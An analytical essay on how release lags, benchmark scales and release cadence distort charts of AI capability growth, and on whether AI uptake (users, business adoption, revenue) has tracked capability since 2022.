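Most charts of AI capability place each model at its release date, so capability growth can seem to speed up when it has not. If a developer starts releasing models sooner after training them, its line on the chart gets steeper for a while even though its research is going no faster. Charts usually leave out models that a developer keeps to itself, so the public record can lag well behind what AI systems can already do.

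Both main capability measures have this problem. Epoch AI lists its ECI scores by release date, and Globaia's time-horizon chart, based on METR's data, connects the models that were leading when they were released.

### What a changing lag does to a trend

Suppose capability grows by g points a year when we date each model by the end of its training. A model that finishes training at time s, with a release lag of L, comes out at time s + L. If the lag changes by L′ months for each month of training, then models trained one month apart come out 1 + L′ months apart. The gain in capability between them is the same, so the apparent rate is

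g/(1 + L′)

A constant lag, however long, makes L′ zero, so it moves the line to the right without changing its slope. A falling lag makes L′ negative and the line too steep.

In an invented example, capability grows by 10 points a year, and the lag between training and release falls from six months to two for models trained a year apart. The lag's rate of change, L′, is then −4/12, or −1/3, and growth measured by release date looks 1.5 times as fast as it is.

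| Training ends (month) | Lag (months) | Release (month) | Score | Apparent growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 100.0 | – |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 102.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 105.0 | 15 |
| 9 | 3 | 12 | 107.5 | 15 |
| 12 | 2 | 14 | 110.0 | 15 |
| 15 | 2 | 17 | 112.5 | 10 |
| 18 | 2 | 20 | 115.0 | 10 |

The developer releases a year's worth of progress in eight months. Once the lag stops falling, apparent growth drops back to 10 points a year, which an observer could easily mistake for a slowdown. If the lag instead rose from two months to six, growth would look three quarters as fast as it is.

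A shrinking lag can make growth look faster only until the lag reaches zero. For growth to look R times as fast for T months, the lag must fall by (R − 1) × T months. Eliminating a six-month lag can therefore make growth look 1.5 times as fast for at most a year, or twice as fast for at most six months.

### How long developers wait

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished pretraining the model (the initial training on a huge body of text), according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*. Pretraining ended about three months before ChatGPT launched, so the first large wave of chatbot users got a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. OpenAI spent part of the seven months on further training and testing, so it held back the finished model for less time than that.

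The wait for o1 was longer. Buck and Anders write that the project, then codenamed Q*, existed by November 2023 and that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. They think competition has since pushed companies to release models fairly soon after training and testing them. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but it did not keep the model secret for long. A METR chart that Brinton reproduces in *If it's not safe for the public* shows an early version in use inside the company by late February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

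Q* and Mythos Preview are about 27 months apart by when their developers had them internally, but only about 19 months apart by public announcement. Progress would therefore look roughly 1.4 times as fast on a chart of public dates. The true distortion was probably smaller, because the Q* of November 2023 is unlikely to have been as good as the o1 that OpenAI released. The comparison also mixes two developers.

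It is unclear whether shorter safety testing explains faster releases, because the published testing times show no clear trend and developers often don't publish any. The blogger miclchen used Claude to collect published times for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked the results. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. METR (2026) then had ten business days with Opus 5.5.

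Cutting outside testing would barely change the slope. If developers reduced it from three weeks to one over a year of training, and nothing else changed, growth would look about 4% faster. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some evaluators want to test models during training. That could shorten the wait after training a little more, with a similarly small effect on the charts.

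The lag could also grow again. Buck and Anders expect a company confident of its lead, perhaps because its own AI is speeding up its research, to feel less pressure to release its best models. Public charts would then understate the company's progress just as that progress was speeding up.

A proposal by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would make progress look faster than it is. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) suggests that no developer should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for 90 days. Developers would have a strong reason to release models at once. If a two-month lag disappeared over a year of training, growth would look 1.2 times as fast as it really was, even if the rule were slowing research down.

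### More releases, smaller steps

People also take frequent releases as a sign of faster progress. *Plotting AI model release cadence* shows yearly releases rising at Anthropic and OpenAI, while DeepSeek releases about one model a quarter. It warns against charts of cumulative releases, which go up as long as a company releases anything.

A rising number of releases per year is weak evidence of faster capability growth, because growth is the number of releases times the average gain from each. Two releases a year that gain six points each produce the same growth as twelve that gain one point each.

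Between late September 2024 and the end of February 2025, four models in turn raised the highest Epoch AI score among models without step-by-step reasoning, by 1.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.8 points, or 4.9 in total. A single release, o1-preview, had raised the overall record by 5.8 points. The smallest of the four gains came from a new version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and was much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's range is 124.3 to 136.9 for the older version and 132.7 to 137.6 for the newer one.

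Small steps also shorten the time a model leads. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, and the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The shorter lead alone doesn't mean that progress has become four times as fast, because more competitors releasing more often will shorten leads at any rate of progress. If rivals gain 12 points a year, a model that starts 12 points ahead leads for a year, and one that starts three points ahead leads for three months.

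Frequent releases bring the public record closer to the true frontier because an improvement no longer has to wait for the next big launch. But they do this by shortening the average lag, so they too steepen the trend only while releases are becoming more frequent.

### A model with few users and large effects

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous. It gave selected partners access so they could fix their software first. A survey of AI users would have found almost nobody using the model.

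The effects were much easier to see. Companies and researchers publish software flaws in a public register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, had disclosed. The total for June 2026 was about 1,550, slightly more than three times the monthly record of about 490 from before Mythos Preview. In July it reached around 2,500, about five times the old record. Epoch AI first reported around 1,500 flaws for June, more than 3.5 times the earlier record, but has since revised both figures.

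Better AI was probably not the only cause. Epoch AI notes that people had also become more interested in looking for flaws, and it puts Anthropic's accompanying security initiative at more than $100 million. By June there was also another capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released in April and matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

Mozilla's results with its Firefox browser are better evidence that the model itself mattered. According to The Decoder, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. The same organisation was checking the same browser only two versions later, although it may have searched harder the second time.

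Disclosures also rose outside the 21 large organisations, but much less sharply. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 1,905 high and critical flaws across the whole register for February and 4,125 for June. Subtracting the 21 organisations leaves between 1,400 and 1,900 for February and about 2,600 for June. Disclosures elsewhere therefore rose by roughly 35% to 80%, while the 21 organisations more than tripled their previous record. Something was raising disclosures generally, but the larger rise was among the organisations where Anthropic's partner programme was most likely to have an effect. The calculation is approximate because Epoch AI's counts change as organisations amend their records.

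Disclosures also lag, because the register dates flaws by publication, not discovery. Partners were using Mythos Preview before the April announcement. By 22 May, Anthropic claimed that the model had helped find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, some of them still unpublished. Dating the advance from the June spike would place it more than three months too late.

### Putting unreleased models on the chart

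In the autumn of 2026, outsiders got an unusual look at models a developer had withheld. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, for both public and internal models, including three internal models from July to October 2026. The latest of these, which METR calls Model 4, scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for the public Opus 5.5, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026).

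Brinton compared Anthropic's best internal and best public models for each day from late February to late September and found an average gap of about five points. METR's trend for that period rises by about 29 points a year, so five points is about two months of progress. At the earlier rate of 15 points a year, five points would have been four months. Because models are improving faster, a two-month lag now leaves the public about twice as many points behind as it once did.

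Adding the newest internal models made measured progress at Anthropic look somewhat faster. A document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model had put growth since late 2025 at about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate is 1.9 times, and Globaia attributes the difference mainly to the newer unreleased models. That gap is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

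The added models matter more for the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out a view that one could defend with public models alone, that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redraws METR's chart in several ways and agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. The internal models are therefore decent evidence that growth sped up, and weaker evidence that it nearly doubled.

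How METR dates models could also affect its estimate. Brinton notes that METR dates internal models from when most Anthropic employees could use them. This removes the release lag for those models, but if METR dates older public models from their release, the lag appears to fall to zero at the end of the chart. If the newest models appear two months early for this reason, fourteen months of progress would look like twelve, and a true speed-up of about 1.6 times would look like 1.9.

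But a falling lag could not explain the whole speed-up. For growth to look 1.9 times as fast for a year, the lag would have to fall by nearly 11 months, and OpenAI kept even o1 secret for less time than that.

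## Have AI capability and AI uptake moved together since 2022?

AI capability and AI uptake have both risen a great deal since 2022, but they have not reliably sped up or slowed down together. Uptake grew during a year when the highest measured capability barely rose. When the rate of capability growth then nearly doubled, consumer use began growing faster within months, while business use kept growing at about its old rate. More recently, Anthropic's revenue grew at close to its usual pace in a year when its models seem to have improved about twice as fast as before.

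The useful comparison is whether uptake sped up when capability growth did, and whether uptake ever changed speed when capability growth had not. Comparing totals doesn't help, because any two things that keep rising, such as a child's height and ChatGPT's user numbers, will look closely related on a chart.

### 2023 to early 2024: a year with the same best model

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, scores 125.8 on Epoch AI's ECI. The next model to beat it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, came out 352 days later and scores 126.6. Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as it adds results, so they change slightly between versions of the index. The uncertainty ranges on both scores are more than 12 points wide, so there could have been some real progress that the scores don't show. But METR's time horizon was also about the same for both models, at roughly four minutes. OpenAI was working on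 unreleased models that year, so the frontier probably advanced more than the public models showed.

ChatGPT kept gaining users, though the published figures conflict. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the second 100 million users took about a year, which implies a total near 200 million in early 2024. The reports that Epoch AI cites put the total at 110 million in January 2024. The figures may measure different things, such as monthly and weekly users. They suggest that ChatGPT gained between 10 million and 100 million users in a year when the best AI models hardly improved.

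The free version of ChatGPT, which most people used, had not improved much on this scale either. It ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. The original GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 on the ECI, and the November 2023 Turbo version scores 117.2.

Word of mouth and publicity are enough to explain this kind of growth, as in the Bass model. Growth was also much slower than in ChatGPT's first two months, when it gained its first 100 million users. The year is good evidence that uptake can keep rising for a year without an improvement in frontier capability. But growth might have slowed less with a better model, so the year is only weak evidence that capability doesn't matter to users.

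### From April 2024: faster progress, then more users

Epoch AI estimates that ECI growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI connects both changes to the rise of reasoning models and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for getting things right. The April date is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the timing matches only approximately.

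Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the models released up to a certain date, then checked how well each curve predicted later models. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch filled in the days between releases, which keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

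Progress sped up on three of the four capability measures in that analysis: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

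Growth in consumer use sped up around the end of 2024, several months after capability growth did. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the share of the US population using ChatGPT weekly grew by roughly 5 percentage points a year until it reached 10%, and then by 40 points a year until it reached 30%. Of the four episodes, this one provides the strongest evidence of a link between capability and uptake.

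Better frontier models alone cannot explain the growth in users, though. Reasoning models produced most of the gain at the frontier, but before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and about 7% of its paying Plus subscribers used one on a given day. A change in the free product is a more plausible cause. In May 2024 OpenAI gave free users limited access to GPT-4o, which has an ECI score of 128.3, almost ten points higher than the GPT-3.5 model some of them had been using. The release raised OpenAI's best score by only about one point, because GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 127.3 in April. If better AI did bring in the new users, paying customers already had most of that capability.

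Businesses reacted much less. Business use in the Census survey grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, and the published figures imply growth of about 60% the year before. The first year includes some months after April 2024, which blurs the comparison, but these figures show little effect from the near-doubling of capability growth. The second year's gain in percentage points was almost twice the first year's, but the early part of an S-curve looks like that even when nothing has changed.

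### 2025: one measure of uptake falls while another soars

Capability growth stayed high over 2025 as a whole, although the Census survey showed AI use at large firms slipping that summer and some readers concluded that AI was losing momentum. The best ECI score rose nearly 12 points in eleven months, from 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) to 154.0 in November 2025 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro).

Measured progress was slow in the same months that large firms seemed to be pulling back, but both slow patches were probably noise and their timing a coincidence. The best score was 148.8 on 10 June, with o3-pro, and only 150.3 on 7 October, with GPT-5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro then added 3.7 points in one release. The uncertainty range on a single score is around 4 to 7 points wide for the leading models of that year, so four months is too short a period to judge a trend.

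Revenue in 2025 moved in the opposite direction from the Census line. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Capability growth had also risen since early 2024, so by this measure capability and uptake appear to have sped up together.

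Much of that acceleration comes from combining companies that grow at different rates. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and that Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. As an invented example, suppose one company's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and another's grows tenfold, and the faster-growing company starts with 5% of the total. Their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold in the first year, 4.3-fold in the second, 5.5-fold in the third and 7.1-fold in the fourth, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

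How AI uptake compared with capability in 2025 depended on the measure of uptake. Uptake appeared to stall among large firms in the Census survey, grow steadily among American adults and boom when measured by AI companies' revenue.

### 2026: faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic is the most informative case because estimates exist of both how fast its models improved and how fast its sales grew.

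The capability estimate comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

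That interval understates the uncertainty. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from every developer, the speed-up was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. For its overall conclusion about well-specified tasks, METR says it would not be surprised by any value from about 1.3 to 3.

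Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

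It is also uncertain how long the faster pace will last. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained that model with more computing power than its earlier trend would predict. If so, progress could slow again once computing power returns to trend. But METR, which saw internal data on the subject, is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

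By contrast, time horizons grew very fast in 2026 but no faster than they had been growing when the year began. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, with the best public models reaching 27 hours. But *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the estimates METR had published at the start of 2026, already put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not come by November. The AECI result is therefore evidence about Anthropic more than about AI in general, as METR's lower figure for all developers also suggests.

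### Did Anthropic's revenue speed up as well?

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a report on the company's amended share-sale filing. At that pace, its revenue over a full year, known as run-rate revenue, would be $68 billion.

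Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, only slightly faster than the roughly tenfold growth Todd had already given as usual for the company. Over the same period, its measured rate of capability growth rose by around 90%. If revenue growth had sped up in the same proportion, tenfold would have become about 80-fold (10 to the power 1.9), and Anthropic would have taken in over $110 billion in that quarter. It is hard to see where it would have found the computers to serve so many customers. Fast-growing companies also tend to slow down as they get larger, so better models may have prevented a slowdown. The revenue figures can't rule that out, but nobody would have guessed from them alone that the models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

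The quarterly figures are more dramatic and more misleading. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, to $11.6 billion, and by 47% in the third. Used as a gauge of capability, revenue would show a surge in the spring and a sharp slowdown in the summer. Over six-month periods, however, revenue growth was almost steady. The second-quarter growth rate implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion, so revenue grew 3.4-fold in the half-year up to the first quarter and 3.6-fold in the half-year after it. A few large contracts starting a month earlier or later could produce much of the difference between two neighbouring quarters.

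In its filing, Anthropic attributes the third quarter's growth to higher usage, partly offset by about $600 million of "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts". Adding the $600 million back would raise the quarter's growth from 47% to about 52%, so lower prices explain very little of the drop from 144%. This calculation probably overstates their effect, because some customers will have used more when prices fell.

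"Higher usage" is also more a description than a cause. It could mean more customers, or the same customers giving Claude more work, and either could follow from better models, a new product or competitors' troubles. The price cuts make the cause even harder to identify, because when a better model arrives at a lower price, an increase in usage reflects both.

A shortage of computing power may have held back Anthropic's sales. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term deals. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation programme. A company pays extra for short-term capacity when it has more work than its own computers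 can handle. That suggests customers still wanted more of Anthropic's models than it could cheaply supply, even though its growth had slowed.

### How much can four episodes show?

| Period | Measured capability | Uptake | Did they change speed together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to early 2024 | Best ECI score up by 0.8 points | ChatGPT gained 10 million to 100 million users | No. Use grew while the frontier was flat |
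| April 2024 to spring 2025 | ECI growth up by 90% | Weekly ChatGPT use went from 10% to 30% of the US population in about six months. Business use kept to its earlier growth rate | Consumers yes, businesses hardly |
| 2025 | Best ECI score up by nearly 12 points | Use at large firms slipped in the summer. AI companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold | Depends on the measure of uptake |
| October 2025 to autumn 2026 | AECI growth at Anthropic 1.9 times its earlier rate | Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, against about tenfold before | Barely |

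Four cases would be too few to show that capability and uptake move together, even if they all agreed. If the two were unrelated and each episode had an even chance of showing them change together, all four would match one time in sixteen, and at least three would match about 31% of the time. An analyst who could choose between two unrelated measures of uptake in each episode would find a match in all four about 32% of the time. Most of these episodes had more than two measures to choose from. Allowing uptake to lag by a few months or a year would make matches even easier to find.

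The 2023 episode is enough to refute the idea that uptake grows only when frontier capability does, and the 2025 Census figures show that one measure of uptake can fall while capability continues to rise. The episodes are much weaker evidence that faster capability growth speeds up uptake. Consumer use in late 2024 is the only good example, and the release of a better free model could also explain it. If the effect takes years, as it did with factory electrification, none of these episodes is long enough to show it.

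### Can we trust the capability side?

The comparison also assumes that we can tell when capability growth speeds up. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we can't, because capability has no natural scale. The difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as the difference between 20°C and 30°C, but nobody can compare the differences between three AI models in this way. Test scores can roughly rank models, but they don't measure how far apart the models are.

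The ECI calculates gaps from a formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. With α set at 1, a model that scores 50% is one unit more capable than a model that scores 27%, and a model that scores 88% is two units more capable than the one that scores 50%. These distances depend on the choice of curve, and another S-shaped curve might fit the results equally well but give different distances.

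The time horizon has the same problem, more visibly. METR estimated it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. Lewis notes that if hours were the true scale of capability, that one step would be larger than all previous progress in AI. On a scale of doublings, the step was a little over one, and GPT-4's successors had already achieved six. A steady trend in doublings is a rapidly accelerating trend in hours, and we can't determine from the data which scale to use.

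This objection is strong against claims of gradual acceleration but weaker against a sudden break. Suppose true capability is some smooth function f of the ECI score x, and f always rises with x. Then true capability grows at

f′(x) × (growth in x)

where f′(x) is how much true capability a point is worth at that level. Just before and just after a sudden change, x is almost the same, so f′(x) is too. If ECI growth doubles overnight, growth in true capability also doubles overnight, whatever f is. Had ECI growth instead doubled gradually over three years, points might have become less valuable along the way, and true capability might not have sped up at all.

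The 2024 speed-up only partly satisfies this condition, because in Epoch AI's tests several curves that bend gradually predicted almost as well as a sudden break. The argument also assumes that f stayed the same, and Lewis gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. If researchers changed how they designed tests in 2024, both the ECI and the time horizon could have bent then. Lewis therefore warns against treating the two as independent confirmation of each other. Both measures also rely heavily on programming and similar work.

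Tests for the strongest models are also becoming expensive. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's November update added longer tasks but relied on estimates of how long people would need for them. The measurements are therefore weakest for the most recent period, where it matters most whether progress is speeding up.

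### Work that a computer can check

Progress seems to have been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to other work. METR tested this in its November update with tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and METR's earlier work found exponential trends in several other fields, though from different starting points. The gap may therefore be mostly in the level of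 ability, with models worse at judgment than at coding but improving at both.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between the levels of AI capability and use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares charts of task length with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. Extending METR's measure with ECI scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than such charts would predict.

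The 133-fold gap is probably too large, because it relies on an extrapolation. METR's own November result is 27 hours at 50% reliability, and 80% horizons have typically been about a fifth as long. That would put METR's 80% horizon at a little over five hours, or around 27 times OpenAI's. Differences in the tasks must account for some of the remaining gap. METR gives its agents self-contained problems with clear instructions, while an engineer at OpenAI may give an agent a vague or impossible task. But customers also have vague problems, so their uptake may follow OpenAI's shorter horizon more closely than METR's.

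If so, capability and uptake should move together most closely in programming, where much of the work can be checked. There is some sign of this. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its Claude Code tool spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The user may not be paying attention for all of that time, since an agent can work unattended. Still, the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, whose work depends far more on judgment, averaged an hour and a half a week.

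## Does slow uptake show that capabilities are missing?

Slow uptake is good evidence that AI cannot yet do a whole job as a new employee would. It is much weaker evidence that AI lacks a particular narrower skill, because the law, old software or a badly designed product can keep a firm from using a capable tool. People who argue about what slow uptake shows often have different capabilities in mind.

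### Hiring an AI instead of a person

Outside programming, firms have been slow to get much value from AI, and a common explanation is that new technologies take a long time to spread. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls this explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse, and argues that the models lack abilities that most work requires.

Patel cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares AI to skilled, experienced immigrants. They join the economy immediately, without waiting for firms to reorganise around them, and Byrnes expects an AI with the same abilities to do so too. Patel thinks the AI would have an easier time because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever its other copies had learned. A firm may also choose badly when it hires a person, but it could run another copy of a model it had already vetted.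 Firms regularly accept the trouble of hiring people, so they should accept the smaller trouble of taking on an AI.

Patel argues that AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist described judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that it isn't worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. A human worker learns such tasks from a few corrections.

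Patel also treats revenue as evidence that capabilities are missing. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel says AI companies' revenue is four orders of magnitude lower because the models are "nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers". Patel's estimate of the gap looks too large. Patel later puts human wages at $50 trillion, and one ten-thousandth of that is $5 billion, but Anthropic alone was earning at a yearly rate of $9 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 its yearly rate was $68 billion, about 1/700 of those wages.

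AI revenue depends on price as well as ability. Suppose AI could fully replace a worker who earns $50,000 a year, but competition between developers pushed its price down to $500 a year. AI revenue would then be 1% of the wages it replaced. Low revenue is therefore weaker evidence of missing ability than low use is.

The comparison with immigrants is strongest for office jobs that need no licence. A firm can hire a foreign accountant without rebuilding its offices, whereas factories had to rearrange their machines to get the most from electric motors. If an AI could do everything a remote employee does, most of the usual reasons for slow diffusion would disappear. But even a highly skilled foreign surgeon usually has to pass exams, and often has to repeat years of training, before operating. So even on Byrnes's comparison, a fully capable AI could spread slowly in medicine.

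Patel's commercial interests do not obviously favour this argument. He takes the need for custom training tasks as a sign that models cannot learn for themselves, and Labelbox, a sponsor of the podcast, sells such tasks.

### A new forecast and an old argument

In December 2025, Patel expected human-level AI within "the next decade or two". By November 2026, Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027, mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Patel argues that AI research is similar because researchers can easily check whether a new method trains a better model.

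In the 2025 essay, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could work out how to build human-level AI while lacking a child's ability to learn. Patel now thinks it could, by trying a great many ideas and keeping those that improve measurable results.

Patel changed his forecast but kept his argument about slow diffusion. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still holds that models' poor learning makes them less productive, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". By this account, a model can make historic advances in a narrow field and still be unable to do an ordinary job. Someone who judged AI only by how many video editors it had replaced would have missed the progress that changed Patel's forecast.

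### Why a capable system can spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor think better models would not remove some causes of slow uptake. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they list the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though better technology exists and the cost of doing without it is enormous.

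In software engineering, a tool can be very good at its task and still change the job only modestly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work even before AI. If AI made that third ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the whole job would go about 1.4 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.5 times as fast (calculated from Narayanan's rough figure).

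Patel could fairly reply that deciding and delivering are abilities too, and that an AI with those abilities would speed up the other two thirds. But this changes the question from whether AI can write code to whether it can replace an engineer. Modest productivity gains are evidence against AI being able to replace an engineer, but not much evidence about whether it can write code.

Narayanan goes further and argues that AI's economic potential "is not gated by capability". On this view, today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving, as people removed the obstacles to using them. But Narayanan also suggests that firms with disappointing results may know something about AI's limits that the industry doesn't. These firms' most common concern is reliability, and a lack of reliability looks a lot like a missing capability.

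Narayanan and Kapoor have a stake in this too. They are turning their essay into a book, due in 2027, and Narayanan leads a research team that develops ways to evaluate AI agents. But they concede in their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### Two fast curves

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel put the "cope" argument to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei replied that capability and diffusion are two separate exponential curves, with diffusion following capability. He said AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

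Amodei's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He says start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies do, although a developer can set up Claude Code easily and the work itself should not make developers at large companies slower to start. A large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, and its leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how 3,000 developers will begin using it.

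Amodei and Patel disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei does not think that human-level AI already exists and just lacks customers, and says that everyone in Washington would know if it existed. He also says that deployment is being held back because models cannot yet operate a computer reliably enough. Patel accepts that diffusion could cause "a slight slowdown".

The idea of two curves is hard to test because almost any sales figures fit it if the lag between the curves can be any length. Amodei does give a range for the lag, saying that if AI matched a "country of geniuses", trillions of dollars in revenue might follow within one or two years, or five at most. That would be much faster than the decades Narayanan expects, but Amodei's estimate is about AI that did not exist at the time of the interview.

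Anthropic benefits if investors believe that its models are improving quickly and that any shortfall in sales is temporary. Its spending offers some evidence that Amodei believes this himself. He said Anthropic would not buy $1 trillion of computing power a year for late 2027, because it would go bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion. A company that expected immediate diffusion would buy more, but Anthropic's caution could also reflect doubts about how fast capability will grow.

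### Heavy users and typical users

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure how much capability goes unused. It compares people on ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan by how many reasoning tokens the model produced for them, as a sign of how hard their requests were. Users at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. This implies that they also sent roughly two and a half times as many messages, though percentiles do not multiply exactly. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times the typical Plus user's total.

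Everyone in the first comparison had the same plan, so price and access to models explain little of the difference. Some business users also leave features unused. Among active ChatGPT Enterprise users, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

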